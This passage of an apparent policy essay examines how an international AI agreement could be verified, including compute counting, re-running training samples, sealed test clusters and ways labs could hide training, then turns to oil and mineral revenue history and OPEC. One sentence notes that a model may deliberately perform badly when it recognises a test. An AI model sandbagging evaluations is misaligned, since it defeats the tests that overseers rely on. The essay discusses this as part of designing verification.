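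A more direct check is to repeat part of the work. The company saves copies of its model at intervals during training, along with the data used in each interval. It gives the inspectors a coded fingerprint of each copy, so that it cannot change the files later without being detected. The inspectors pick some intervals at random, repeat the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and check whether the result approximately matches the next copy. If a tenth of the intervals were false, checking 30 would have about a 96% chance of exposing at least one. The inspectors would then compare the total work declared with the work the chips could have done, in case the company had used spare capacity for something else.

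A company might still invent records that pass these tests, and researchers have not yet developed a secure and efficient way to prevent it.

Employees are another source of evidence. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Keeping that many people quiet is hard, and a whistleblower programme needs no new technology. But a government could restrict secret work to a small, closely watched group, and anyone in China who reported a state secret to foreign inspectors would take a grave personal risk. As AI does more of the research, fewer people will know what a lab is doing.

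### Checking a model without handing over its weights

Chatham House says China cannot accept outside access to model weights and training processes. This is a serious objection to verifying limits by re-running samples of work. American companies would probably object to such access too. Even METR's embedded team at Anthropic cannot see how the models are built.

One solution is a sealed cluster that neither side controls alone. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the inspecting government supplies and guards the computers, while the inspected government guards the room and everything that leaves it. The company loads its model, the computers run the agreed tests, and only a short result such as "pass" or "fail" comes out, so no foreign official would see the weights. Harack and colleagues propose a similar data centre that both sides have verified.

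The cluster could also run safety tests before a release. Inspectors would record the fingerprint of the model that passed and later check that the company was selling the same one. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried confidential testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy tools. That trial involved willing partners in friendly countries, but a Chinese lab would have to put its best model into computers that American officials had supplied, and trust its own engineers to find any hidden transmitter. A model may also perform badly on purpose when it recognises a test, which better security can't prevent.

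Governments could avoid much of this difficulty by limiting computation, which inspectors can estimate from a site's chips and power use without access to a model. To enforce a rule about what a model learns or what it is for, inspectors need evidence about its code and data. A limit on computation is therefore easier for Beijing to accept, though computation is a cruder measure of danger.

### Falling compute needs

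As training becomes more efficient, a fixed limit on computation allows increasingly dangerous models. Scher and colleagues cite a yearly fall of two-thirds in the computation needed to train a model of a given ability, which is a threefold gain in efficiency. Other estimates of the yearly gain run as high as 60-fold. The highest ones probably count more sources of progress, such as better data and training on the answers of stronger models.

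The next table shows how many H100s a 100-day run would need to produce a model as capable as the one in the worked example. The middle row is an illustration.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 145,000 | 48,000 | 16,000 |
| 10 times | 145,000 | 14,500 | 1,450 |
| 60 times | 145,000 | 2,400 | 40 |

At the lowest rate of efficiency improvement, the training run would need fewer than 10,000 chips after about two and a half years, making it hard to see from space. At the highest rate, this would take about eight months. Satellites could therefore help police the extra year or two that Amodei wants if efficiency improves slowly, but probably not if it improves very fast.

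Baker and colleagues accept that governments probably cannot keep a particular capability out of reach indefinitely. They think verification should instead cover the newest and most powerful models, so that governments have time to prepare defences before others can build equally capable ones. If preparing defences took too long, governments could restrict chip production or large experiments on new training methods, which would cost the industry far more.

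### Several sites, and computing after pre-training

A lab could split a secret training run across several data centres. The 145,000 chips in the example would fit into 15 sites of just under 10,000 each, at or below the smallest size that satellites can reliably find. Linking distant sites used to slow training badly, but Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are far smaller than frontier models. Belfield concedes that such advances would weaken his case for international controls on chips.

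The best solution is to count chips wherever they are. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend this because they think rogue data centres would be difficult to detect. If a registry covered nearly every chip, a lab would gain little by dividing its chips among 15 buildings. The weakness is again the chips that companies sold before the registry began.

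Labs are also doing more of their computing after pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. They improve the model with reinforcement learning and get better answers by letting it work longer on each question. A limit on the size of one training run could miss both. A company could also start with an existing model and improve it in several runs, each below the limit.

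Inspectors could respond by counting all of a company's large-scale computing, including its work for customers. That would close most of the gap, but the checks would be much more intrusive because the records would include customers' private data. Reinforcement learning is also hard to recognise from outside, because the model spends much of its time attempting tasks, as it does in normal use. Kimpson's experiment did not test whether a sensor could distinguish reinforcement learning from normal use.

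### Which limits governments could check

Governments could already verify a ban on very large new data centres, unless a country made an exceptional effort to hide one. Inspectors could also confirm that a known data centre was switched off. A complete halt at known sites would therefore be easier to verify than a partial limit, but much harder to negotiate. Harack and colleagues also consider joint research projects verifiable today, because the partners can see how the project uses their contributions.

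Limits on what data centres compute include a cap on the size of training runs, rules about training data and compulsory tests before release. Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify such limits today but could after five years of serious effort. Ansari cites estimates that chips that securely count their own operations could take up to eight years to become common. Governments can start research on verification without a treaty, and they have reason to hurry, because keeping count of chips will become harder if more countries learn to make them.

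No known method could reliably check limits on small-scale work. Inspectors cannot find every container of 100 chips, recall every copy of a published model or stop a researcher from thinking of a better training method. Limits on military uses are almost as difficult to check. Harack and colleagues rate the chances of verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of effort. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions is therefore unlikely to be verifiable. An inspector might confirm that a drone waits for a human order, but its owner could change the software the next day.

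## How states took a public share of oil and mineral wealth

Taking a share of AI profits would be simpler than policing limits on AI development, because companies already keep accounts and charge for their products, while inspectors would have to find hidden chips. Governments have taxed and owned oil fields and mines for decades, and proposals for public AI funds often cite Norway or Alaska. The history of oil and mining also shows how a country can gain a large share of the income and then lose it.

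### The surplus in a barrel of oil

Economic rent, or surplus, is the income from an asset beyond what is needed to keep capital and labour at work on it. Suppose a barrel of oil sells for $70 and has a full cost of $25, which covers exploration, drilling, wages and the minimum return that investors require. The rent is the remaining $45. If the state takes 78% of the rent, it receives $35.10. The company keeps $9.90 on top of the minimum return, so it would still rather produce the barrel than leave it in the ground.

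In principle, a high tax on rent can therefore raise a lot of money without stopping worthwhile production. But a company knows its costs better than the tax office does and has a reason to exaggerate them. Rent also rises and falls by a larger percentage than the price. If oil falls from $70 to $40, a drop of 43%, the rent on this barrel falls to $15 and the state's share to $11.70, a third of what it was. A government that has committed all its oil income to salaries and pensions will then have to borrow or cut spending.

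### Royalties, profit taxes, shares and funds

A royalty gives the state a fixed share of the value of output. It is easy to collect because officials only have to measure quantity and price, and it brings in money from the first barrel. But it does not vary with costs. The table compares a 12.5% royalty with a 78% charge on rent and a half share owned by the state, for a low-cost field and a high-cost one. The company's figures show its earnings above its normal return.

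| Charge on a $70 barrel | Cheap field, cost $25 | Costly field, cost $65 |
|---|---|---|
| Royalty of 12.5% | State $8.75; company $36.25 | State $8.75; company −$3.75 |
| Special tax of 78% of rent | State $35.10; company $9.90 | State $3.90; company $1.10 |
| State owns half and pays half the costs | State $22.50; company $22.50 | State $2.50; company $2.50 |

The royalty takes much less than the tax from the cheap field, yet it would stop a company from developing the costly one.

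A special profits tax avoids this problem by letting companies deduct their costs. Norwegian Petroleum's *The petroleum tax system*, an official guide, explains how Norway reaches a combined rate of 78%. On a profit of 100 crowns, a company first owes 22 crowns in ordinary company tax. It then pays a special tax of 71.8% on the remaining 78 crowns, which comes to 56. Since 2022, companies have been able to deduct an investment from the special tax base in the year they make it. If they have too little income to use the deduction, the state refunds its value the next year. The state therefore takes most of the gain from a successful project but also bears much of the cost of a failed one.

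Companies can also lower their tax by selling oil cheaply to a related company abroad. Norway prevents this with a price council, which sets the oil price that companies must use in their tax returns.

When the state owns a share of an oil field, it normally pays that share of the investment and receives the same share of the income. Private companies then invest less of their own money, and officials learn how the business works. But the public also shares the losses when a well is dry, and a government that both owns and regulates an oil company may be tempted to enforce the rules less strictly.

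A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund that lets the state save resource income and spend it later. The fund itself collects nothing from companies. Delaying the spending can protect other industries, because a rush of oil money tends to push up wages and the exchange rate, which makes their exports too expensive. Economists call this Dutch disease, after the Netherlands' experience with gas in the 1960s. A fund may also help oil investment, since a government with savings has less reason to raise oil taxes suddenly when its budget is short.

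### Norway's waterfalls

Norway's approach to oil grew out of its experience with hydropower. Around 1900, foreign investors were buying waterfalls to generate electricity for factories. In his *Henry George Lecture at St. Johns University* (2024), Trygve Slagsvold Vedum, then finance minister, said that by 1906 foreigners owned three quarters of the waterfalls that industry had developed. Opponents of state control warned that it would scare away capital that Norway badly needed.

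Norway's parliament passed a temporary law in 1906, known as the Panic Act, to prevent a foreign takeover of the country's waterfalls. According to *Energy Policy in Norway* (1983), the permanent Concession Act of 1917 had the wider aims of public control and the best economic use of national resources. It still requires private buyers of large waterfalls to obtain a licence. A 1909 law had already established that investors could profit from a power station for decades, but that ownership would pass to the state when the concession ended.

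Norway's state, counties and municipalities now own 90% of the country's generating capacity, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Energy's *The History of Norwegian Hydropower in 5 Minutes*. When oil companies arrived in the 1960s, Norwegian officials already had half a century of experience granting foreigners temporary rights to a resource.

### The terms for oil

In October 1962 Phillips Petroleum, an American company, offered Norway $160,000 a month for the right to explore its part of the North Sea. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Energy's *Norway's oil history in 5 minutes*, the government saw this as an attempt to gain exclusive rights and refused. In 1963 Norway declared that the state owned whatever lay under its seabed. In 1965 it awarded 22 licences to a range of companies, whereas Denmark gave a single consortium a monopoly over its continental shelf. Norway had therefore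 established state ownership of the oil before Phillips found the huge Ekofisk field in 1969.

In June 1971 a parliamentary committee led by Rolf Hellem set out ten principles that Norwegians now call the oil commandments. Gjerde's *The 10 oil commandments* prints them in full. All the main parties supported the principles, which called for national control of all operations, a state oil company, new industry based on petroleum, and bringing most oil ashore in Norway, but did not mention saving the oil revenue.

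Norway's parliament created a state oil company, Statoil, in 1972. It also created a separate directorate to oversee the industry, so that the same body would not both sell oil and supervise its sale. The state would have a 50% share in each new production licence. In 1975, Norway added a special tax on oil profits.

Statoil grew so fast that by the early 1980s a large part of the state's revenue depended on it, which became a political problem. The government and the opposition agreed to move about half of Statoil's licence holdings into a portfolio that the state owns directly, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *Petoro* (2018). The change took effect on 1 January 1985. Statoil, now called Equinor, joined the stock exchange in 2001, and the state still owns 67% of it.

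Wood Mackenzie's *Norway upstream fiscal summary* reports that Norway's combined petroleum tax rate has been 78% since 1992. Between 2013 and 2018, Norway lowered ordinary company tax from 28% to 23% and raised the special tax from 50% to 55%, according to KPMG's *A Guide to Norwegian Petroleum Taxation* (2018). Because the combined rate stayed the same, companies could plan for fields that take decades to pay off, even though oil prices collapsed in the middle of that period.

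Where the state also owns part of a field, its share of the surplus is higher than the tax rate. If it owns 30%, it receives 30 crowns of every 100 in surplus directly and 78% of the other 70 in tax, a total of 84.60 crowns. In 2025 the state's net income from petroleum was about 664 billion crowns, or $70 billion. A slightly earlier estimate in Norwegian Petroleum's *The government's revenues* put taxes at 57% of this income, the direct stakes at 36% and Equinor's dividend at 5%.

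### A fund that grew out of failures

Norway's fund is now the largest in the world. It was worth 22,014 billion crowns (roughly $2.3 trillion, or about $400,000 for every Norwegian) on 30 September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). The economic historian Einar Lie used government archives in *Learning by Failing* (2018) to show that the politicians of 1971 had not planned this outcome and that the fund's rules came out of earlier policy mistakes.

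Arent Skjæveland, who led the Finance Ministry group that worked out the spending rule and so has reason to praise it, gives a similar account in *Handlingsregelen 25 år* (2026). He writes that from 1975 to 1980 Norway spent its oil income before earning it, and that it then spent the income roughly as it came in until 2000.

In 1983 a government committee decided not to rely on a savings fund because it doubted that politicians would leave the money alone. Finance Ministry officials had the same doubts. When parliament created the fund anyway in 1990, the officials wrote rules that made deposits very unlikely. Oil income first had to cover the deficit in the rest of the budget, and the fund would receive only what was left.

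For several years Norway had no oil money left to put in its fund. Oil prices had collapsed in the winter of 1985–86, and by the early 1990s unemployment had tripled and the three largest banks had failed. The ministry estimated the 1992 budget deficit at 12% of GDP after removing oil income, interest and the effects of the recession, close to the 13% deficit Sweden had during its debt crisis. Skjæveland suggests that the empty fund may have helped its designers, because nobody was competing for the money and they could quietly establish that the fund would invest only abroad and that all spending from it would go through the ordinary budget.

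The government then tightened its budget for several years and made the first deposit in 1996. It was also lucky that China's growth pushed up oil prices and that horizontal drilling got more oil out of existing fields. By 2000 voters and well-known economists were pressing ministers to spend more.

The government responded with the spending rule of March 2001, which let it spend, on average over time, the fund's expected return after inflation, then estimated at 4% of the fund's value a year. Ministers remembered the crisis so well that officials had to persuade them it was safe to spend that much. The government lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017. Under the rule, it can spend more in a recession and should spend less in a boom.

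The Norwegian government planned to withdraw 579 billion crowns in 2026 (Arctic Today, *Norway raises oil gas revenue forecast to 78 billion for 2026*, 2026), about 2.7% of the fund's value at the start of the year. Politicians from every major party have kept to the rule, though some have looked for ways around it. One proposal would have treated the cost of replacing a lost frigate as a kind of loan so that it did not count as spending.

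Voters' support for the rule also has local causes, which are harder for other countries to copy than the 3% figure. In an essay in Norges Bank's *On managing wealth* (2012), Lie points to the trade unions in export industries. They would normally want higher public spending, but their members would lose their jobs if oil money made Norwegian goods too expensive. He also mentions a farming tradition in which each generation tries to hand on the land in good condition.

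### Alaska's yearly cheque

In 1969 oil companies paid Alaska about $900 million for drilling rights near Prudhoe Bay, several times the state's annual budget. The state spent most of it within a few years. With a pipeline about to open, many Alaskans wanted to put some of the new oil income where politicians couldn't spend it.

In 1976 Alaskans amended the state constitution. Article IX, section 15, requires the state to put at least 25% of its mineral royalties and lease payments into a permanent fund, and the state may use the principal only for investments that produce income. Later legislation raised the share to 50% for newer leases. The requirement doesn't cover the state's taxes on oil production and profits, so Alaska saves a much smaller part of its oil income than Norway does. At a typical royalty of 12.5%, the state would receive $8.75 from a $70 barrel before transport deductions,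 and the 25% minimum would require it to put about $2.19 of that into the fund.

Alaska's constitution protects the principal of the Alaska Permanent Fund but not its earnings. In 1982 the state began paying part of those earnings to residents as a yearly dividend, which parents also receive for their children. The legislature first wanted to pay more to people who had lived in Alaska longer, but the US Supreme Court struck this down in *Zobel v. Williams*. The state instead paid everyone the same amount, which was $1,000 in the first year.

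Jan Qvigstad, then deputy governor of Norway's central bank, argues in another essay in the Norges Bank collection that the cheques give Alaskans a strong reason to protect the fund. The principal has largely been protected, and by 2025 the fund held more than $80 billion. But residents also came to expect the cheque. Alaska had abolished its personal income tax in 1980, so when oil prices fell in 2014, the government had few other sources of revenue.

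In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, which cut it to $1,022. The state supreme court ruled the following year that the legislature must approve each dividend, even though the 1982 law sets a formula for it. A 2018 law limits withdrawals to about 5% of the fund's average value, and legislators argue every year about how to divide the money between dividends and public services. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. After inflation, the 2025 payment was worth about a third of the first dividend.

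### Botswana's diamond partnership

Botswana was one of the poorest countries in the world when it became independent in 1966, with about 12 kilometres of paved road. In 1967, geologists from De Beers, the South African diamond company, found a huge deposit at Orapa. That same year, the government passed a law that gave mineral rights to the state. President Seretse Khama's ethnic group gave up a claim to the diamonds on its land, which helped prevent a fight between regions over the money.

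The government of Botswana and De Beers formed a joint company, now called Debswana, in 1969. The state began with 15% and raised its share to 50% in 1975, once the mine's value was clear. Dividends, a 10% royalty and company tax together give the state roughly four fifths of Debswana's profits. De Beers supplied the engineers and sold the diamonds, and it kept investing because the remaining fifth was still valuable.

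Botswana's mineral income paid for roads, schools, clinics and water supplies. From 2002, with help from foreign donors, the country also offered free HIV treatment. From the 1990s the government followed a guideline that mineral income should pay for investment, including in education and health, while other taxes covered the remaining running costs. In 1994 it set up the Pula Fund to hold savings abroad. The economy grew faster than almost any other for three decades, and Botswana became an upper-middle-income country.

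Diamonds created few jobs in Botswana, though, and inequality and unemployment are still high. The country also never found another export of similar size. When demand for natural diamonds dropped, partly because of cheaper laboratory-grown stones, the government drew heavily on its savings. The economy shrank by about 3% in 2024, and voters removed the party that had governed since independence.

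### Britain without a national fund

Britain had much the same geology as Norway and also took a large share of oil income. In the early 1980s it combined a 12.5% royalty with a petroleum revenue tax of up to 75% and ordinary company tax. The government took almost £90 of an extra £100 of income from a profitable field: £12.50 in royalty, about £66 of the remainder in petroleum tax, and half or more of what was left in company tax.

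The British government spent its oil revenue through its ordinary budget. Ministers considered a special oil fund in 1978 and decided against it. Oil revenue peaked at about £12 billion in 1984–85, or 3% of GDP, and helped to pay for unemployment benefits and tax cuts. Britain founded a state oil company in 1976, but Margaret Thatcher's government began selling the company's oil fields to private investors in 1982. The Shetland Islands council, by contrast, negotiated payments from the companies that used its oil terminal and saved the money in a local trust.

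Comparison with Norway makes Britain's decision not to set up an oil fund look worse than it was. Britain had more than ten times as many people, so a fund would have been worth far less per person. Norway saved almost nothing before the mid-1990s, and British production peaked in 1999, just before the long rise in oil prices. Oil revenue also reduced Britain's borrowing, which benefited later taxpayers. Even so, British voters cannot identify an asset that oil paid for, and no rule required ministers to explain how much of this temporary income they were spending.

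### How Nauru lost its fortune

Nauru, a Pacific island of about 10,000 people, had some of the world's richest deposits of phosphate, which farmers abroad used as fertiliser. Australia, Britain and New Zealand mined the phosphate for decades and paid the islanders very little. Nauru became independent in 1968 and had bought out the mining operation by 1970, after which the state and local landowners received all the profits. For a time Nauruans had one of the highest average incomes in the world, with free public services and no income tax.

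Nauru's government put part of its phosphate income into a trust for the years after the deposits ran out, and by about 1990 the trust held more than A$1 billion. Its managers bought hotels and a 52-storey office tower in Melbourne. The state also ran an expensive airline, and public money backed a musical about Leonardo da Vinci that failed in London in 1993. The trust published few accounts, and governments borrowed against its property to cover their deficits.

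By 2004 Nauru could not repay its debts, and receivers took over its buildings in Australia. The phosphate was nearly exhausted, and mining had left most of the island unfit for farming. Nauru came to depend on foreign aid and on payments from Australia for holding asylum seekers. It started a new trust fund in 2015, this time with foreign donors helping to supervise it.

The table compares the five cases.

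| Case | Main instruments | Share taken | Use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Special tax, field stakes, Equinor shares | 78% of extra profit, plus income from stakes | Saved abroad; about 3% of the fund spent each year | Fund of about $2.3 trillion |
| Alaska | Royalties and taxes | Royalty often 12.5%, plus taxes; at least a quarter of royalties saved | Dividends and public services | Fund of more than $80 billion; yearly disputes |
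| Botswana | Half of the mining company, royalty, tax | About 80% of Debswana's profits | Roads, schools, health, some savings | Rapid growth; still dependent on diamonds |
| Britain | Royalty and special tax; briefly a state company | Almost 90% of extra income at the peak | Ordinary budget | No national fund |
| Nauru | Full ownership | All profits after 1970 | Public services, property, an airline | Most of the fund lost |

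Britain's top rate was higher than Norway's, and Nauru took a 100% share. The size of the state's share therefore does little to explain which countries ended up with lasting wealth.

### The obsolescing bargain

In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon proposed an explanation for how governments win such large shares. A company has the stronger position before it invests, because it can go to another country and only it has the skill to find out whether the deposit is worth anything. The government therefore offers generous terms. Once the company has built a mine or platform, it cannot move it. By then the risk of finding nothing has gone, and local officials have learned the business. The government can now demand more, and the company will usually accept because leaving would cost it even more. Vernon called the original deal an obsolescing bargain.

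Botswana fits the thesis closely, because its stake rose from 15% to 50% once the Orapa mine was producing. Nauru went further and bought the whole operation. Norway's first licences, issued in 1965, set a 10% royalty and gave the state no general right to take part. After Ekofisk, Shell and Esso themselves offered a 12.5% royalty and a 30% state share for two promising blocks, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum. The state soon made a 50% share its standard, and it applied the special tax of 1975 to existing fields as well as new ones.

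Besides sunk investment, higher oil prices helped states take a larger share. The price of oil roughly quadrupled in 1973–74, so there was far more rent to divide. *The Norwegian State's Relationship to the International Oil Companies* (Nore, 1979) describes how Norway and the companies bargained in those years over money, how fast to produce, and how much of the related business would go to Norwegians.

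The thesis holds less well when a government needs new investment. Norway stopped charging royalties on new fields after prices collapsed in 1986. In 2020, when the pandemic cut demand for oil, it let companies immediately deduct the full cost of an investment, plus another 24%, from the special tax base. Alaska lowered its production tax in 2013 to encourage drilling, and voters upheld the cut in a referendum a year later. Britain has raised and lowered its rates many times. The combined rate reached 78% in November 2024, the same as Norway's, but British companies had much less reason to expect it to last.

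A company's bargaining power therefore falls once it has spent money it can't recover, and rises again when it can credibly threaten to withhold its next investment. A government that demands too much from old fields may get no bids for new ones. Norway and Botswana left their partners enough profit to keep them investing. Oil-producing governments later acted together to strengthen their position.

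### What separated success from failure

In Norway, Alaska and Botswana, the state owned the resource, or had settled who did, before most of the money arrived. That made it easier to bargain with companies and prevented many disputes at home. But Britain also owned its oil, and Nauru controlled its phosphate from the start of its boom, so ownership helps a state collect rent but does not ensure that it saves any.

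A competent government mattered more. Skjæveland credits Norway's existing institutions with protecting it from the corruption that has followed resource wealth elsewhere. Botswana had very few graduates in 1966, but Khama kept experienced foreign civil servants until local staff could replace them. Nauru had a tiny administration, and the people who managed its trust faced little outside scrutiny.

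The rules for withdrawing money also mattered. Norway's fund invests abroad in thousands of companies, and parliament sees every withdrawal in the budget. Skjæveland warns that a fund that invests at home tends to become a second budget, paying for projects that ministers have already rejected in the regular one. Nauru's trust also invested mostly abroad, but it bought a few large properties that governments could mortgage. Investing abroad is therefore little protection if a government can borrow against the assets.

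A rule for saving oil revenue also needs people who will defend it. Export workers defended Norway's rule, and dividend recipients defend Alaska's, although they defend the dividend at least as strongly as the savings. British voters received their share through lower taxes and public spending, so no group stood to lose when the government saved none of the oil revenue.

These conditions come from a handful of cases that people chose because they already knew the results. Good government may explain both the fund and the prosperity, in which case copying the fund alone would achieve little. Whether a fund looks like a success also depends on when it is judged. In 1992 Norway's fund was empty and its Finance Ministry was warning that the state might struggle to borrow, while Nauru's trust held about A$100,000 for each islander.

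## How oil-producing governments acted together

Norway, Botswana and the other governments in these cases each bargained with companies alone. In the early 1970s a group of oil producers bargained together, and within about ten years they controlled the price of their oil and most of the profit. From 1982 many of the same governments tried to limit their output jointly, with far less success. Comparing the two attempts gives the closest historical evidence on when governments that host powerful companies can cooperate.

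### Iran on its own

The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, now BP, ran Iran's oil industry under a 1933 concession, and the British government owned most of its shares. According to figures cited in *The Oil Issue in Iran* (Painter and Brew, 2023), the company made £115 million in net profit from 1933 to 1948 and paid £118 million in British taxes, but paid only £69 million to Iran. Iran therefore received about 23% of the three sums combined.

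Iran's finance minister asked for half the profits, a share Venezuela had recently obtained from its own oil producers. In 1949 the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company offered a higher royalty instead, but kept the other terms of its concession, which ran until 1993. Iran's parliament refused to ratify the offer. In March 1951 it voted unanimously to nationalise the industry, and Mohammad Mossadeq, who had led the campaign, soon became prime minister.

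Iran now owned oil that it could hardly sell. The company threatened to sue anyone who bought it, and a British court in Aden ruled that one tanker's cargo still belonged to the company. The other large oil companies didn't buy the oil either. The US Senate's Subcommittee on Multinational Corporations (1975), in *Establishing the American Presence in the Middle East*, explained that a company with concessions of its own would fear setting a precedent as well as being sued. Iranian production fell from 242 million barrels in 1950 to less than 11 million in 1952.

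European customers barely noticed the loss of Iranian oil, because the companies pumped more in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Iraq. Kuwait's output roughly doubled in two years. In June 1952 Anglo-Iranian announced that other sources had made up for the lost supplies, according to *Anglo-Iranian Oil Company*, The Mossadegh Project's archive of its statements. The neighbouring governments had promised Iran nothing and earned money on every extra barrel, so they had good reason to help the companies defeat it.

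The boycott left Mossadeq's government short of money, but it stayed in power until August 1953, when the Iranian army overthrew it with help from the American and British intelligence services. *Oil and the US decision to overthrow Mosaddeq*, a 2024 article, argues that the US government wanted both to fight communism and to control Iran's oil. In 1954 a consortium of Western companies took over production. Anglo-Iranian held 40% and American companies another 40%. Iran kept formal ownership of the oil and received half the profits, but the companies decided how much to pump.

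### Five governments found OPEC

In the 1950s, oil companies paid governments tax based on a "posted price", which the companies set themselves. They cut this price in February 1959 and again in August 1960 without asking the governments, whose income fell as a result. The posted price of Saudi light crude fell from $2.08 to $1.80 a barrel. If production cost 10 cents a barrel and the state took half the remainder, its income fell from 99 cents to 85 cents a barrel.

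A month after the second cut, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela met in Baghdad and founded the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC). Their first resolution addressed what had happened to Iran. It barred members from accepting higher exports or better prices from companies that punished another member for carrying out a unanimous OPEC decision.

OPEC achieved little in its first ten years. The oil companies did not cut posted prices again, and they agreed to change how they counted royalties, which was worth a few cents a barrel to members. But oil was plentiful, and members still competed to sell more of it. In 1965 OPEC drew up a plan to share out increases in production, which members largely ignored.

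### Libya finds a weak company

Muammar Gaddafi's government, which took power in Libya in 1969, supplied around a quarter of Western Europe's oil. Its bargaining position was unusually strong because Libyan oil did not depend on two routes that had closed. The Suez Canal had been closed since 1967, and in May 1970 an accident in Syria shut a pipeline that carried Saudi oil to the Mediterranean.

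Libya put the most pressure on Occidental, an independent American company that got nearly all its foreign oil there. *The Seven Sisters* (Sampson, 1975) describes how Occidental briefly became the largest producer in Libya, and how Exxon recognised that Occidental was far easier to pressure than the established companies. Unlike Exxon, Occidental could not replace lost Libyan oil from fields elsewhere.

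The Libyan government ordered Occidental to reduce its output by almost half. Occidental's chairman, Armand Hammer, asked Exxon to sell him replacement oil at close to cost, and Exxon refused. In September 1970 Hammer accepted a 30-cent rise in the posted price and an increase in the tax rate from 50% to 58%. The other companies in Libya accepted similar terms within weeks.

In 1951 the companies had stood together against Iran, but this time they left the weakest of them to settle alone.

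### From Tehran to full ownership

Other governments quickly demanded what Libya had won. Iran and Kuwait obtained a 55% tax rate that autumn, and Venezuela raised its rate to 60%. The companies feared that each new deal would become the starting point for the next, so in January 1971 they asked to negotiate one settlement with all of OPEC. The US Justice Department let them bargain as a group despite antitrust law. The Gulf governments insisted on separate talks and threatened to cut off supplies.

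In the Tehran agreement of February 1971, the companies accepted a 55% tax rate for six Gulf states, an immediate rise of about 35 cents in the posted price, and further increases each year. In return, the governments promised to keep these terms for five years. Libya obtained a rise of about 90 cents in the Tripoli agreement a few weeks later.

The governments also wanted to own the oil operations. A participation agreement of October 1972, negotiated mainly by Saudi Arabia's oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, would give Gulf states 25% of the companies' local operations immediately and 51% by 1982. Kuwait's parliament thought the share too small and refused to ratify the agreement. Algeria and Iraq had already nationalised foreign companies without waiting for an agreement. Iraq found buyers for its oil in France and the Soviet bloc, so it could withstand a boycott like the one that had defeated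 Iran.

The five-year promise made at Tehran lasted less than three years. In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, OPEC's Gulf members raised the posted price by 70% without the companies' consent. Colgan (2013) points out in *40 years after the oil crisis could it happen again* that Arab producers made a separate decision the next day to impose the better-known oil embargo on the United States.

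The embargo did much less than the price rise to change who controlled oil. The companies could no longer set the price of oil, but they could still redirect it around the world. When Arab producers also refused to sell to the Netherlands, the companies tripled their deliveries there from Nigeria and doubled those from Iran. Sampson reports that the Dutch suffered no greater shortage than other countries.

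The table shows roughly what Saudi Arabia received for a barrel of light crude. The figures are based on an assumed production cost of 10 cents and, from 1971, include a 12.5% royalty that companies deducted before tax. They exclude income from the state's ownership stake.

| Date | Posted price | Tax rate on profit | State's income per barrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1959 | $2.08 | 50% | $0.99 |
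| September 1960 | $1.80 | 50% | $0.85 |
| February 1971 | $2.18 | 55% | $1.27 |
| October 1973 | $5.12 | 55% | $3.05 |
| January 1974 | $11.65 | 55% | $7.01 |

The state's income per barrel thus rose more than eightfold between 1960 and 1974, mostly because of the higher price. The main producers then took over the industry. Kuwait bought out its foreign partners in 1975, Venezuela nationalised its industry at the start of 1976, and Saudi Arabia finished buying Aramco, the American consortium there, in 1980. After these takeovers the state kept nearly all the profit from production, compared with half in the 1950s. That profit grew much larger when prices jumped again after the Iranian revolution of 1979.

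Cooperation only partly explains the oil producers' gains. Demand for oil had grown very fast, and by the early 1970s American wells had almost no spare capacity to make up for a shortage. Even if the producers had been divided, they would probably have won better terms.

### Why limiting output was harder

A joint tax rise and a joint cut in output tempt governments to defect in different ways. Suppose ten countries each sell 2 million barrels a day and collect $1 of tax on each barrel. If they all raise the tax to $1.30, each collects 30% more from the oil it already sells. A country that kept the old rate to attract oil companies would have to sell 30% more oil to collect as much. Kuwait could easily increase its sales by that much in 1951, but few producers could have done so quickly in 1971.

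Suppose the companies have gone, and the same ten countries sell the oil themselves at $50 a barrel, with costs of $10 a barrel. Each sells 2 million barrels a day and earns $80 million. They agree to cut output by a tenth, which raises the price to $60, so each sells 1.8 million barrels and earns $90 million. If one country secretly returns to 2 million barrels, the price falls to $59. That country earns $98 million, and each of the others earns $88.2 million. Every member has the same reason to cheat, and if they all do, the price returns to $50 and each earns $80 million again.

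Every member government gained at once from taking more from the oil companies, at least while the market was tight. But an agreement to hold back output created the prisoner's dilemma from the simple model of the AI race, because any member could gain by breaking it.

OPEC introduced formal quotas in March 1982, after high prices had reduced demand and brought new oil to market from the North Sea, Alaska and Mexico. Many members exceeded their quotas, while Saudi Arabia cut its own output to support the price. By the summer of 1985, Saudi Arabia was producing about a quarter of what it had in 1981. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2015), the Saudis grew tired of cutting output and more than doubled production in 1986. The price of oil fell by more than half and stayed low for the rest of the decade.

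### Colgan's test of the quotas

Jeff Colgan, a political scientist, tested whether OPEC restrains its members in a 2014 study in the journal *International Organization*. He looked at production rather than prices, because many things affect the price of oil and a group that does not reduce production is not a working cartel. He asked four questions about the years since OPEC introduced quotas, although the first also drew on countries that had joined earlier:

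- Do countries slow the growth of their production when they join?
- Do members keep to their quotas?
- Does a member's production change when its quota changes?
- Do members extract their oil more slowly than similar countries outside OPEC?

OPEC membership and quotas appear to have had little effect on how much oil countries produced. Production grew at almost the same rate in the five years after countries joined OPEC as in the five years before. Between 1982 and 2009, OPEC as a whole produced more than its quotas allowed in 96% of months, and its nine main members exceeded their quotas by 10% on average. Changes in those members' quotas explained less than 2% of the monthly variation in their combined production.

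The fourth test is the most important because OPEC might set its quotas low to allow for some cheating. Colgan compared the share of known reserves that 42 oil-producing countries extracted each year. OPEC members extracted a smaller share, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once he accounted for factors such as reserves per person and the risks facing investors. A country with huge reserves and a small population has less need to pump quickly, whether or not it belongs to OPEC.

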